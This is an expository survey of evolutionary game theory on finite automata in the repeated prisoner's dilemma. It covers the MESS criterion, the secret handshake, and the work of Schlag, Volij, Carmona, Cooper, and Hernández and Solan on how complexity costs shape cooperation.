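To show that Tat-for-Tit is a MESS, we must check every possible mutant. No machine averages more than 3 against it, and a machine that averages exactly 3 must eventually settle into mutual cooperation, because each defection gains 1 and then loses at least 2 in the next round. Tat-for-Tit therefore also averages 3 against any such mutant. Two copies of the mutant always take the same action when they play each other, so they average at most 3, the payoff from (C,C). If they average less than 3, condition 2 holds. If they average 3, payoffs tie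 and only size matters. Both one-state machines average less than 3 against Tat-for-Tit, so every mutant that ties has at least two states.

### The secret handshake

The last row of the table shows why ALLD fails. When playing against ALLD, a grim mutant does worse than ALLD would only in the first round, which doesn't affect its long-run average, and it cooperates forever with other grim mutants.

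*Efficiency in Evolutionary Games* (Robson 1989) introduced this trick, which its subtitle calls the secret handshake. Robson considers any game that has several ESSs with different payoffs, and introduces a mutant that carries a costless signal and checks each opponent for the same signal. The mutant plays the inefficient ESS against opponents without the signal, as residents do, and a better ESS against opponents with it. It therefore earns as much as residents do when it meets them, and more when it meets another mutant. Robson's signal is separate from the game, but in a repeated game an unusual opening move can serve the same purpose.

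Binmore and Samuelson's setting allows the same attack on partial cooperation. Suppose the residents use the four-state machine that opens with two rounds of D, then alternates between D and C, and returns to its first state after any unexpected move. A mutant can add one state in front of these four. It plays C in the new state, stays there as long as the opponent also plays C, and moves to the residents' first state if the opponent plays D.

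| Match | First machine's payoffs by round | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Resident against resident | 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 3, … | 2 |
| Mutant against resident | 0, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 3, … | 2 |
| Resident against mutant | 4, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 3, … | 2 |
| Mutant against mutant | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 3 |

If mutants make up a share ε of the population, residents average 2 and mutants average 2 + ε. The mutants have an advantage however few they are, so the residents' machine is not a MESS.

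The residents cannot protect themselves by punishing the odd opening move forever, because they would need a punishing state that they never use with each other. A smaller mutant without that state would play identically and replace them under condition 3. A MESS therefore uses all its states when it plays itself, so any state a resident enters after the odd opening move is one that two residents also reach when they play each other. The mutant can move to its own copy of that state, and from then on the two machines play exactly as two residents would. If the residents average less than 3 with each other, the mutants earn that same average against residents and 3 among themselves.

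Many inefficient equilibria of the ordinary repeated game depend on punishments that never occur, and those punishments would also stop a handshake. A preference for simplicity leads the residents to drop them, and cooperating mutants can then spread because they earn higher payoffs.

This shows which machines cannot last, but not where a population will end up. The mutant in the table is not a MESS either. When it plays copies of itself, it never leaves its first state, so ALLC can replace it. Grim can likewise invade ALLD, but ALLC can then replace Grim and ALLD can replace ALLC, as described earlier, which returns the population to where it started. The MESS definition does not determine whether such a population would ever reach Tat-for-Tit.

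The invasion also depends on how complexity enters preferences. The mutant has five states and the resident has four, so if each state costs a fixed amount c, the mutant's advantage is ε − c and a group of mutants smaller than c would fail. Under MESS, the cost becomes negligible before the group of mutants does. According to Swinkels and Samuelson (2003), this order of limits separates MESS from the standard ESS definition extended to lexicographic preferences. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity*, found that a folk theorem replaces the efficiency result when the cost is positive.

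### Populations of several machines

Condition 3 allows machines to enter a population if they are the same size as the existing machines and earn the same payoff, so a population that starts with only Tat-for-Tit can become mixed. Binmore and Samuelson therefore say that their definition makes it impossible to ignore mixed populations, in which different machines may coexist symbiotically.

The alternating machines from the previous section give a simple example of symbiosis. One type starts by taking and the other by giving, and the two types average 2 when they meet. Two takers defect against each other forever. Two givers cooperate once, then both try to take and defect forever after. So each type averages 1 against its own kind. If takers make up a share p of the population, they average 2 − p and givers average 1 + p. The rarer type always does better, so selection pushes the population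 towards equal shares, where both types average 1.5.

A test that compares a mutant with a single resident machine would miss this population, because neither type would last long on its own. The handshake is also harder because some residents open with C and others with D, so a mutant cannot identify itself by its first move alone. But residents who open with C always defect in the second round, so a second C can serve as the signal.

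A three-state mutant can exploit this by cooperating until the opponent defects, then taking, and then giving and taking in turn like the residents. Against either type of resident, it ends up alternating and averages 2, and against its own kind it averages 3. The residents average only 1.5 with each other, so the mutant invades. Binmore and Samuelson prove for mixed populations in general that only outcomes with the highest total payoff, called utilitarian outcomes, can survive. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that total is 6, so the surviving machines average 3 each.

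The mixture of Tat-for-Tit and its toothless version is less secure. The two machines play identically, so their shares can drift, but a mutant can take advantage of the toothless machines. One such mutant is a three-state machine that defects in the first round, keeps defecting until the opponent defects again, and then cooperates. Against a toothless machine, it never stops defecting and averages 4. Against Tat-for-Tit, it soon triggers a punishment, after which both machines cooperate and average 3. If a share s of the population is toothless, the mutant averages 3 + s, which is more than the residents earn for any s above zero.

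Probst (1992), in *Evolution, Automata and Repeated Games*, strengthened MESS so that it applied to whole collections of machines, and found that no collection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma satisfies the stronger condition. He takes this as a sign that MESS itself is unstable. When he also assumes that the simplest mutants appear more often than others, viable populations exist again. They contain only five types of three-state machine, all of which cooperate with each other and respond optimally to the frequent mutants.

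The third state is useful if the simplest mutants are ALLC and ALLD. Tat-for-Tit exploits ALLC, but it keeps trying to cooperate with ALLD and averages only 0.5. A machine that opens like Tat-for-Tit but defects forever once its opponent defects against its cooperative state averages 1 against ALLD, and still averages 4 against ALLC and 3 against itself. Because ALLD appears regularly, the punishing state is used, and selection no longer removes it. But the result now depends on which mutants appear and how often, as well as on a preference for simplicity.

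### Efficiency without fair shares

In a symmetric game such as the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome with the highest total payoff also looks fair, because both players get 3. It need not look fair when players have different roles. Suppose a machine is equally likely to play as player 1 or player 2, and the players can sustain either (3, 3) or (6, 1.5), while each can secure only 1 alone. A machine averages 3 under the first arrangement and 3.75 under the second. Mutants that recognise each other and use the second can therefore invade a population that uses the first, even though player 2's payoff falls by half.

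The loss to player 2 doesn't stop the invasion because the same machine also benefits when it plays as player 1. This reasoning makes sense for a strategy that passes between people who change roles, but less so for employers and workers. They rarely trade places, and a strategy used only by workers gains nothing when employers do well.

The utilitarian result doesn't determine how players divide a total that is the same under every division. In Torstensson's bargaining game, two players take turns demanding a share of a pie of size 1. After any rejection, the talks may break down, and then one player gets an amount x smaller than 1 and the other gets nothing. Delay risks losing part of the total, and Torstensson finds that machines satisfying the MESS conditions agree immediately. But if x is more than one half, they can support any division that gives at least x to the player who would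 get x after a breakdown. With x = 0.6, that player's share can be anything from 0.6 to the whole pie. If the players reasoned backwards from later offers, they would reach a single division, which would give that player close to 0.8 if breakdown is unlikely.

Binmore, Piccione and Samuelson, in *Evolutionary Stability in Alternating-Offers Bargaining Games*, also find immediate agreement in the original version of this game, in which the players are impatient and there is no breakdown. The modified test rules out waste in all of these games, but it restricts who gets what much less.

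### A test with explicit dynamics

MESS tests whether a population could resist each possible invasion, but it doesn't follow the population over time. Schlag has to change the payoffs to check whether a selection process would lead to the same machines. Players in an endless game never reach a point where they can reproduce or copy each other, so Schlag discounts later rounds and treats δ as the probability that the game continues. He also replaces the lexicographic cost with a small cost c per state. In a continuous process, mutants become rarer but never disappear, so payoffs almost never tie exactly and a tie-breaking rule would almost never apply.

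Discounting alone makes MESS much weaker, because the handshake now lowers a mutant's payoff. In the half-cooperative population above, with δ = 0.99, a mutant loses about 0.02 against each resident by opening with C. The gain from meeting other mutants covers this loss only if mutants make up about 2% of the population, but a machine fails the MESS test only if an arbitrarily small group of mutants can enter. Schlag points out that any symmetric equilibrium machine now passes if it returns to its first state after every deviation. MESS therefore allows the same payoffs as Abreu and Rubinstein's symmetric equilibria, from constant defection to near-constant cooperation.

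Schlag instead uses the replicator dynamics, a standard model of selection in which a machine's share x of the population changes at the rate x(E − Ē), where E is the machine's payoff and Ē is the population average. Machines that earn more than the average therefore become more common. He looks for populations that stay close to their original state after a small disturbance and eventually return to it. If several machines do equally well together, he treats all their mixtures as one set and asks whether the population returns to some point in that set.

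His first result is that, for any δ below 1 and any positive c, ALLD is the only machine that belongs to such a set. Any other equilibrium machine cooperates at some point, so it has a look-alike that does not punish defection. Selection does not separate the two, so the look-alike must belong to the same set. But a population of these look-alikes is easy to exploit, so the set cannot be stable.

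However, ALLD has very little protection when players are patient. In a population of ALLD and grim with the standard payoffs, Schlag's formula implies that grim takes over if its share exceeds (1 − δ + c) / 2δ. With δ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, this threshold is about 0.56%. It falls to zero as δ approaches 1 and c approaches 0, which is the discounted counterpart of the free handshake.

Schlag then relaxed the test by considering only populations in which certain mutants have appeared before and survive in small numbers. The important mutant is the three-state exploiter described above, or a close variant. It earns less against Tat-for-Tit than a Tat-for-Tit machine does, but it does well against toothless machines, so it becomes common only if too many machines are toothless. It then harms the toothless machines most, and their share falls.

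With the exploiter present, Tat-for-Tit belongs to a stable set, along with a variant that also moves to cooperation after an opponent's opening C but still punishes later defections. The set can include a few machines that do not punish defection, but on the standard payoffs with δ = 0.99 and c = 0.001, they can make up at most about 1.1% of it. The cost per state must also be less than 1 − δ, or the variant would lose to ALLC, which saves a state and gives up only one point in the first round.

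As players become more patient and the complexity cost of states falls, the protection of ALLD vanishes, but Schlag's formula shows that the protection of Tat-for-Tit approaches one sixth at the standard payoffs. Selection therefore restores Tat-for-Tit and its punishing variant as long as outsiders, including toothless machines, make up less than about a sixth of the population and some of them are exploiters. This is good support for Binmore and Samuelson's choice of machine, though it depends on the continued presence of a particular rare mutant that is absent from their definition.

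Schlag also proved that, under an extra condition, only ALLD, Tat-for-Tit and the punishing variant pass the relaxed test for patient players with small costs. The condition requires, among other things, that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. The standard table does not meet it, because defecting gains exactly 1 in both cases. His analysis covers only sets that contain a population with a single type of machine, so it leaves open whether some permanently mixed population could also be stable.

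## The view that simplicity selects defection or one-shot play

Schlag uses discounting and a positive cost per state to show that ALLD is the only machine in a stable set. Volij reaches a similar conclusion with the standard ESS test, keeping the payoffs and the lexicographic complexity cost of Binmore and Samuelson's model. He also shows that a simple learning process leads to ALLD. Other economists reach much the same conclusion without evolution. They find that players play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round if monitoring each other also lowers their payoffs, or if their strategies must meet certain conditions for a lasting social institution. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means constant defection.

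### A machine that ignores its opponent

Volij's short proof starts with any machine a that has at least two states. When two copies of a play each other, they are always in the same state, so each state leads to one particular next state. A second machine, b, has the same states, starting state and actions as a, but it always moves to that next state, whatever the opponent does.

Machine b plays a fixed sequence of moves, the same one that two copies of machine a produce when they meet. The moves are therefore the same whether a meets a, a meets b, or b meets b. The two machines are also the same size, so selection favors neither, and b's share can grow by chance.

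A population with many b machines is easy to exploit because b never reacts. Defecting against b gains a point in any round where a player would otherwise have cooperated, and it doesn't reduce later payoffs. ALLD therefore earns at least as much against b as b earns against itself. ALLD also has only one state, so it is better even if the payoffs tie.

Tat-for-Tit, the machine that Binmore and Samuelson favour, is an example. Its unresponsive version defects once and then cooperates forever. ALLD averages 2.5 against Tat-for-Tit but 4 against the unresponsive version. If a share s of the population is unresponsive, a rare ALLD player averages 2.5 + 1.5s, which exceeds the residents' average of 3 once s passes one third.

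ALLD has no such weakness. No machine averages more than 1 against it, and ALLC, the only other one-state machine, averages 0. Any mutant therefore either earns less than ALLD or uses more states.

Volij uses a small game to consider the objection that a machine should not be rejected just because an equivalent, harmless one can join it. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

| | Opponent plays s₁ | Opponent plays s₂ | Opponent plays s₃ |
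|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **s₂** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **s₃** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only s₃ is an ESS, because s₁ and s₂ can each enter a population of the other. But s₃ cannot invade a population that mixes s₁ and s₂, because its members always earn 3 and an s₃ mutant would earn at most 1 against them. Volij therefore also tests families of strategies. In a stable family, all members earn the same against each other, and each can resist every outsider.

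No cooperative machine passes this more generous test either. A family that contains a must also contain b, since b can enter a population of a. But ALLD earns more against b than b does, so it can invade b and cannot belong to the family. The only stable family is ALLD by itself. Van Veelen and García use the same construction when players discount the future and each state has a positive cost, and it still works because the look-alike has no more states than the original.

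The proof assumes that a and b are the only machines present while b spreads. If a few of Schlag's exploiters are also present, a and b no longer tie, because the exploiters do more damage to machines that never punish.

### Learning from samples

An ESS has to resist only one kind of mutant at a time. In Volij's second argument, many machines can coexist, and the stability criterion is stochastic stability, which Foster and Young introduced in 1990. A strategy is stochastically stable if a population uses it for a significant share of the time even as random mutations become extremely rare.

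In Volij's model, a fixed, even number of agents can each use any machine with up to n states. In each period, the agents play the repeated game in random pairs. Before the next period, each agent looks at the machines of a random sample of the others, covering less than half the population, and switches to a best reply to that sample. Agents rank replies lexicographically and choose at random among equally good ones.

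This process reaches a population of ALLD users with probability one, even without mutations. ALLD is the only best reply to itself, so once everyone uses it, nobody changes. It remains to show that the population can get there from any starting point:

1. By chance, half the agents may draw identical samples and choose the same machine. In the next period, everyone may happen to sample only that half, and again all choose the same reply.
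2. When everyone uses the same machine, a best reply never needs more states than that machine has, by Abreu and Rubinstein's copying argument. If the agents keep choosing the same replies as each other, their machines can shrink but not grow, so eventually the size stops changing.
3. If the machines still have two or more states, each has several best replies of the same size. These differ only in how they respond to moves that the opponent never makes. One of them ignores the opponent completely, and by chance everyone may choose it.
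4. The only best reply to a machine that ignores its opponent is ALLD, so everyone switches to ALLD.

If the machines shrink to one state before step 3, everyone is already using ALLD or will switch to it from ALLC. There are finitely many possible populations, and each has some chance of following such a path, so the population eventually does.

Bergin and Lipman had shown that predictions based on stochastic stability can depend on which mutations are more likely. Volij's result avoids this problem because the process can settle in only one place even without mutations.

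However, the proof doesn't show how long the population takes to get there. Suppose ten agents all use Tat-for-Tit. Six two-state machines are best replies to it, and only one ignores its opponent, so the chance that all ten agents choose that one in the same period is about one in 60 million. The population may well get there faster by other routes, because ALLD becomes attractive once a sample contains enough machines that don't punish.

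The result also depends on how agents break ties. Volij says that other processes would give the same result, but one natural alternative would not. If agents kept their current machine unless another was strictly better, a population of Tat-for-Tit users would not change, at least until a mutation occurred. Volij's agents can also see how a machine would respond to moves that nobody has made. People who only watch each other play cannot see this.

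The limit on size is a technical condition. Without it, the population might move through ever larger machines, because a best reply to a mixed sample can be larger than any machine in the sample. If each agent samples only one other agent, the copying argument rules out this growth, and Volij's result holds for machines of any size.

### How the two tests treat a mixed population

ALLD fails Binmore and Samuelson's test but is the only machine to pass Volij's, although both tests rank payoff above size. Volij attributes the conflict to how the tests treat a mutant that earns exactly as much against the residents as they earn against each other. In that case, the standard ESS test, which Volij uses, compares the machines' sizes next, and compares their payoffs against mutants only if the sizes are equal. Binmore and Samuelson's modified test compares payoffs against mutants first and sizes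 last.

In the table below, the resident's number comes first in each pair.

| Resident and mutant | Average against residents | Average against mutants | States | Standard ESS test | Modified test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD and grim | 1, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 2 | Mutant fails | Mutant enters |
| Half-cooperating machine and its handshake mutant | 2, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | Mutant fails | Mutant enters |
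| Tat-for-Tit and its unresponsive version | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | Mutant enters | Both can coexist |

The secret handshake works only under the modified test, because under the standard test the mutant's extra state disqualifies it before the benefits of cooperation count.

The standard test assigns each match a utility that reflects both payoff and machine size, then averages over matches. The utility must be higher for a one-state machine that averages 1 than for a two-state machine that averages 1. A grim mutant in a population of ALLD loses by this difference in almost every match and gains only when it meets another grim mutant. If the group of mutants is small enough, the losses outweigh the gains. The modified test averages payoffs over the whole population and uses size only to break exact ties, so any gain from meeting other mutants is enough for grim to do better than ALLD.

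Volij argues that this way of ranking machines has an odd consequence, which he illustrates with a game in which players choose between only two machines. The first, which has three states, cooperates until its opponent defects for the second time, then defects forever. The second, which has two states, defects until its opponent cooperates, then cooperates forever.

Two three-state machines always cooperate with each other. When a three-state machine meets a smaller one, the smaller machine defects in the first round, the larger one does not punish a single defection, and both cooperate from then on. Two smaller machines never cooperate with each other. The average payoff is therefore 3 in every match except between two smaller machines, where it is 1.

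If a share ε of the population uses the smaller machine, its users average 3 − 2ε, while users of the larger one average 3. The larger machine therefore passes the modified test. But if everyone uses the larger machine, any player could switch to the smaller one and still average 3 with one fewer state. The population is therefore not in Nash equilibrium, even though every ordinary ESS is a Nash equilibrium. A player prefers the smaller machine when nobody else uses it but the larger one when even a tiny share of the population uses the smaller, a sudden reversal that expected utility theory rules out.

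The example shows a flaw in the definition, but it does not produce a new prediction for the prisoner's dilemma. If every machine were available, ALLC, which has only one state, could replace the three-state machine, because the two would behave identically in a cooperative population. The three-state machine would then fail the modified test as well.

Heller (2014), in *Language, Meaning, and Games*, reaches a similar conclusion about a different model. Demichelis and Weibull studied coordination games in which players can talk first and have a lexicographic dislike of lying, and found that only the efficient outcome is evolutionarily stable. Heller shows that this result comes from the discontinuity in the players' preferences, not from the small cost of lying.

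Binmore and Samuelson could reply that selection acts on average success in the actual population, which includes mutants. If mutations keep occurring, a few of the smaller machines are always present, and they earn less. Swinkels and Samuelson support this reply by proving that every MESS is a limit of Nash equilibria in nearby games with continuous preferences.

Volij's own example shows how this can happen. Let ε be the smaller machine's share of the population. If each state costs c, the larger machine's payoff is 3 − 3c and the smaller one's is 3 − 2ε − 2c. The payoffs are equal when ε = c/2. With c = 0.01, a population in which 99.5% use the larger machine and 0.5% use the smaller one is in equilibrium. If the smaller machine becomes more common, it does worse and its share falls back. As c approaches zero, so does the smaller machine's share, and the population approaches the one that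 Volij's example rules out.

The same threshold determines whether grim can invade ALLD, since Schlag's formula also gives c/2 when players do not discount the future. The modified test is better if mutants usually arrive in groups larger than this threshold, and the standard test is better if the groups are usually smaller.

Population size therefore matters too. Van Veelen and García point out that when costs are tiny, a single mutation may be enough to pass the threshold in a small population, but many mutations have to coincide in a large one. In their simulations of the infinitely repeated game, with the payoffs used here, cooperation almost disappears when each state costs 0.1.

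Volij also uses this argument against Cooper's explanation of why the efficiency result fails with positive costs. Volij attributes the difference to the choice of evolutionary test rather than the form of the cost. With either kind of cost, the standard ESS test selects ALLD, while neutral stability allows many outcomes.

Volij's case against cooperative machines is stronger than his case for ALLD. A machine that produces the same play as a cooperative machine without responding to its opponent has the same payoff and size, so it can enter the population by drift whether payoff or complexity is compared first. ALLD is stable only if the complexity cost outweighs whatever a small group of cooperators gains from meeting each other, which is hard to defend if that cost is supposed to be negligible.

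### Paying to monitor the opponent

In Volij's model, the unresponsive machine has no advantage over the original, so it can spread only by chance. Banks and Sundaram's *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (1990) gives it an advantage by counting the transitions out of each state as well as the states. Under this measure, a machine whose next state depends on the opponent's action is more complex than one with the same number of states whose transitions ignore that action.

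Carmona (2003), in *A Re-Interpretation of the Concept of Nash Equilibrium*, explains that under this measure, any two finite machines in equilibrium in a two-player game with discounting play an equilibrium of the one-shot game in every round. The result does not require evolution or drift.

Tat-for-Tit shows why the extra charge for transitions matters. The machine has two transitions from each state, one for each move the opponent might make. When two copies meet, each uses only one transition per state, so the other two are unused threats, even though every state is used. A player can remove them by switching to the unresponsive version, which has two transitions instead of four and earns the same payoff. The opponent then does better by switching to ALLD.

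Alternation unravels in the same way, although it passed Rubinstein's stricter test. In Give and Take, a machine stays in the Take state if its opponent refuses to cooperate. In equilibrium the opponent never refuses, so the player can drop that response and simply alternate between D and C. The opponent then does better by always defecting, which earns an average of 2.5 instead of 2.

Players can play a one-shot equilibrium in every round and still vary the outcome from round to round. Carmona gives the example of the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different places. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. The players can alternate between the two without monitoring each other, because going to the agreed place is each player's best choice for that evening. If a player gets 2 at their preferred place and 1 at the other, alternating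 gives each of them an average of about 1.5 when they are patient, while always going to the same place gives one player 2 and the other 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome can't vary in this way because mutual defection is the only one-shot equilibrium.

### Strategies as social institutions

Carmona also derives one-shot play without charging for transitions, by asking what kind of strategy could last as a social institution. Each state of the machine represents a set of social roles, and the transitions are the rules by which people's actions change those roles. Carmona imposes four requirements:

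- **Finite complexity:** the strategy has a finite number of states.
- **Symmetry:** all players share the same states, starting state and transition rule, as people under one legal system do. They may still take different actions in the same state.
- **Global stability:** whatever mistakes people have made, their future payoffs eventually settle at the level they would have had without them. Carmona takes this condition from Kandori's work on social norms.
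- **Semi-perfection:** no player can gain by changing machines during the game. Rubinstein applied this test only to situations that arise in equilibrium, but Carmona applies it in every state.

Under these four requirements, players who discount the future must play a one-shot equilibrium in every round. The first half of the proof uses semi-perfection. If play that starts in one state never reaches another, a player can delete the unreached state without losing anything. Every state must therefore lead to every other, and play passes through all of them in a repeating cycle.

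Global stability requires the players' future payoffs to converge. Because these payoffs also repeat with the cycle, they can converge only if they are the same in every state. Moving to a different state then neither rewards nor punishes a player, so each player chooses the best action for the current round.

The result depends mainly on semi-perfection. Carmona replaces it with the ordinary equilibrium of the machine game, in which players choose their machines once, and gives an example in which they cooperate while the other three requirements still hold. Mutual cooperation pays 6, mutual defection pays 1, and a third action pays 3 if both players choose it. The discount factor is 0.6. The players defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, and any deviation sends them back to the start. They average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 6 = 4, which is more than the 3 from the best one-shot equilibrium.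 As in Abreu and Rubinstein's equilibria, the opening round gives the players a use for the punishing state, but semi-perfection would let them discard it afterwards.

Carmona also considers an intermediate requirement, which counts only the states that the rest of the strategy could still use. Players can then cooperate for a while, but in the long run they settle on one-shot equilibria.

Ruling out alternation in the prisoner's dilemma requires global stability, which looks too strict here. With a discount factor of 0.9, a player in Give and Take expects a future average of about 2.11 just before taking and 1.89 just before giving. Global stability requires these values to settle, but they keep alternating. Still, if a player refuses to give for a few rounds and then resumes, the long-run average remains 2. Alternation therefore recovers from mistakes, and the requirement was imposed to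 ensure such recovery.

Carmona suggests that the result may help explain why societies leave punishment to governments and gangs leave it to their leaders. An enforcer who is indifferent to complexity can maintain threats that nobody expects to be carried out. Everyone else can then follow the simplest cooperative strategy, which has a single state and never punishes anyone.

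## The view that small complexity costs rule out very little

Binmore and Samuelson's model predicts cooperation, and Volij's predicts defection. Cooper (1996), in *Supergames Played by Finite Automata with Finite Costs of Complexity in an Evolutionary Setting*, replaced Binmore and Samuelson's tie-breaking cost with a small fixed cost c per state and found that populations can then be stable at almost any level of cooperation. Hernández and Solan later showed that if players may also choose their machines at random, small costs rule out almost nothing that the folk theorem allows. On this view, the strong predictions come from the models' other assumptions, and complexity costs alone rule out little.

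### What a fixed cost does to the secret handshake

Cooper's result concerns neutrally stable strategies. Let U(a, b) be machine a's average payoff against machine b, minus c times the number of states in a. Machine a is neutrally stable if, for every other machine b, either U(a, a) > U(b, a), or the two are equal and U(a, b) ≥ U(b, b). As Volij states the theorem, if c is positive and small enough, some neutrally stable machine earns an average payoff as close as we like to any value between the payoffs from constant defection and full cooperation. With the standard payoffs, this range is 1 to 3.

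One example is the four-state machine that opens with two rounds of D and then alternates between D and C. Two copies playing each other average 2 per round, and the five-state handshake mutant described earlier does better than that only against another copy of itself. If each state costs 0.01, the mutants die out whenever they make up less than 1% of the population, because each bears the cost of its fifth state in every match but rarely meets another mutant.

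A cleverer design cannot avoid the extra state. To average 2 against the resident, a mutant must at some point play D three times in a row, starting when the resident is in its first state, and then alternate between C and D. The resident makes the same moves throughout, so the mutant has to keep track of its place in this sequence with its own states, and it needs four. If it has exactly four, the sequence fixes where each state leads when the opponent's move matches its own. Two copies always match each other, so they also end up alternating and average 2. A mutant that does better against its own copy therefore needs at least five states. Van Veelen and García make the general point that more cooperative machines need states for identifying the opponent, and then separate states for each kind of opponent.

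Machines with fewer than four states fail because they can never cooperate in the right round, so they average at most 1.75, which is what ALLD earns. ALLD uses three fewer states than the half-cooperating machine but earns 0.25 less, so the half-cooperating machine is neutrally stable whenever c is below one twelfth.

Volij's argument against cooperative machines uses mutants that look like them but don't respond to the opponent's moves. These mutants don't affect this result, because neutral stability only requires that mutants do no better than residents.

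### How small the cost has to be

The same design produces other levels of cooperation if the opening is long enough.

| Opening | Repeating cycle | States | Average | ALLD's average against it | Neutrally stable if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 D | C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 D | D, C | 4 | 2 | 1.75 | 0.083 |
| 20 D | 9 D, 1 C | 30 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.0034 |
| 200 D | 99 D, 1 C | 300 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.00003 |

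Players who rarely cooperate have little to lose, so only a long punishment deters them, and a long punishment takes many states. Any given complexity cost therefore sets a minimum level of partial cooperation. Suppose an equilibrium machine has N states and sometimes cooperates with its own copies. Against ALLD, it cooperates at least once every N rounds, so ALLD averages at least 1 + 3/N with N − 1 fewer states. The machine's average must therefore exceed 1 by at least 3/N + (N − 1)c, where c is the cost per state. With c = 0.01, the minimum of this sum is about 0.34, at N = 17, so no population can be stable at an average between 1 and about 1.34. The gap runs from 1 to 2 with c = 0.1, and from 1 to about 1.035 with c = 0.0001. Cooper's full range appears only as the cost approaches zero.

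With discounting, some average payoffs are ruled out however small the complexity cost is. Van Veelen and García show that a neutrally stable machine other than ALLD must open with some number n of defections. With the standard payoffs, its average payoff must then lie between 1 + 3δⁿ(1 − δ)/(1 − δⁿ⁺¹) and 1 + 2δⁿ. The upper limit is what two copies of the machine get if they cooperate forever after the opening defections. The lower limit is the smallest average payoff that deters defection in the first cooperative round.

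With δ = 0.6, play that opens with one defection allows average payoffs from about 2.13 to 2.2, and play that opens with two allows 1.55 to 1.72. No average payoff between 1.72 and 2.13, or above 2.2, is stable. With δ = 0.9 the two ranges overlap, though van Veelen and García also find smaller gaps within each range.

### Choosing a machine at random

Cooper's players all come from one population, so his theorem covers only equal payoffs. Abreu and Rubinstein's restriction still excludes most unequal payoffs, such as (3.5, 1.5), if each player chooses a machine without randomizing. Hernández and Solan instead let each player draw a machine at random before the game starts. The machine then plays deterministically, and all the machines a player might draw have the same number of states.

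Abreu and Rubinstein objected that randomising is complicated, so a player who prefers fewer states would also prefer not to randomise. Hernández and Solan reply that the person who chooses the machine may have no such limits. They also describe firms that train salespeople and buyers, with longer training corresponding to more states. A salesperson meets buyers from several firms, each with its own training programme, and so faces a random machine even if nobody deliberately randomises.

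Hernández and Solan's simplest example uses the three-action game described earlier. When both players choose from A and B, the payoffs are (1, 1) if their choices match and (3, 2) if they differ. If either plays D, both get 0. Both players first play D for k² rounds. Each then plays A or B, depending on which of two equally likely machines they drew. For the next k rounds, each repeats the action that the other has just shown. Both then play D once and start the k rounds again.

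If the players drew the same action, they earn (1, 1) in those k rounds, and otherwise they earn (3, 2). For large k the expected payoffs approach (2, 1.5), which definite machines cannot reach. Each player needs one set of states for an opponent who shows A and another for an opponent who shows B, and both sets are used because both kinds of opponent occur. Each match still follows Abreu and Rubinstein's matching rule, and only the average over many matches departs from it.

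Hernández and Solan take this to show that randomising adds equilibria even when size only breaks ties. However, their proof considers only deviations to smaller machines, and a larger machine does better. Suppose both players show A. Player 1 can play D out of turn, go through k² rounds of punishment, and then choose B. The opponent's machine has not changed, so it shows A again, and player 1 now earns 3 in almost every round. Player 1 can do this against either kind of opponent and average close to 3 instead of 2. The punishment does not affect the long-run average, and a tie-breaking cost cannot outweigh the higher payoff. The example therefore works only if players cannot enlarge their machines, or if the extra states cost more than player 1 gains from a second try. Hernández and Solan say they do not know which payoffs are possible when players randomise and memory has no cost.

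### Threats, small talk and business

Their main theorem avoids this difficulty by giving each state a positive cost c. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the players can produce the payoffs (7/6, 19/6) with a six-round cycle of one round of (D,D), two of (C,C) and three of (C,D), where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Definite machines cannot sustain this cycle, because player 1 cooperates both when player 2 cooperates and when player 2 defects.

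Hernández and Solan's play has three phases, whose lengths depend on a large number k:

- **Punishment.** Both players defect for k³ rounds.
- **Script.** The players cooperate for k rounds and then defect for k rounds. They go through this pattern k times and finish with k + 1 rounds of cooperation.
- **Regular play.** The players repeat the six-round cycle forever.

Almost any deviation sends the other player's machine back to its first state, which starts another k³ rounds of defection. Hernández and Solan compare the phases to a meeting between strangers who trade threats, make a lot of small talk and then get down to business.

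Player 1's machine has k³ + 2k² + k + 1 states, one for each round of the first two phases. It has no separate states for the cycle, which it plays by reusing states from the script. Player 2's machine has three more states, which it uses for the (D,D) and (C,C) rounds of the cycle. For the three (C,D) rounds, it reuses three defecting states from one of the script's blocks of mutual defection.

A reused state accepts either move from the opponent. If player 1 defects, player 2's machine continues with the script, and if player 1 cooperates, it goes to the next step of the cycle. The lopsided schedule failed in the ordinary machine game because player 2 could save a state by merging two. Here no more states can be merged, and no smaller machine can play the whole sequence. But because a reused state accepts either move, the opponent can deviate there without punishment.

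### Why the opponent cannot find the reused states

Player 1 gets nothing in the three rounds in which only player 2 defects. If player 1 knew which states player 2's machine reuses, it could defect in the first of those rounds. Player 2's machine would then continue the script, whose long blocks of mutual cooperation and mutual defection give player 1 about 2 on average. The machine would restart the cycle at the end of the script, and player 1 could repeat the deviation. Player 1 would average about 2 instead of 7/6 and never face punishment.

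To do this without being punished, player 1 must switch from D to C exactly when the block of mutual defection ends. The right moment depends on where in the block the reused state lies. Player 2 draws one of about k/4 machines, which reuse states in different blocks and at different positions. Once player 1 departs from the agreed sequence, no series of moves can avoid punishment for long against more than one of these machines, and a wrong guess about which machine player 2 drew leads to k³ rounds of punishment.

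Player 1 could guess again after each punishment, as in the three-action game. But every round of punishment looks the same, so player 1 needs its own states to count the rounds and remember which guess comes next. Hernández and Solan prove that a machine needs a separate set of k³ states for each version of the opponent it learns to exploit. Exploiting one more version adds at most 3 points with probability 4/k, or at most 12/k in expectation. The extra states cost ck³, so the search lowers player 1's net payoff if c is above 12/k⁴.

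The cost must also be low enough for the players to keep their large machines. A player who switches to a smaller machine cannot follow the whole sequence, faces punishment from nearly every version of the opponent, and averages little more than 1. The proof requires c to be below η/4k³, where η is slightly less than the smaller of the two players' gains over 1. Here the smaller gain is 1/6.

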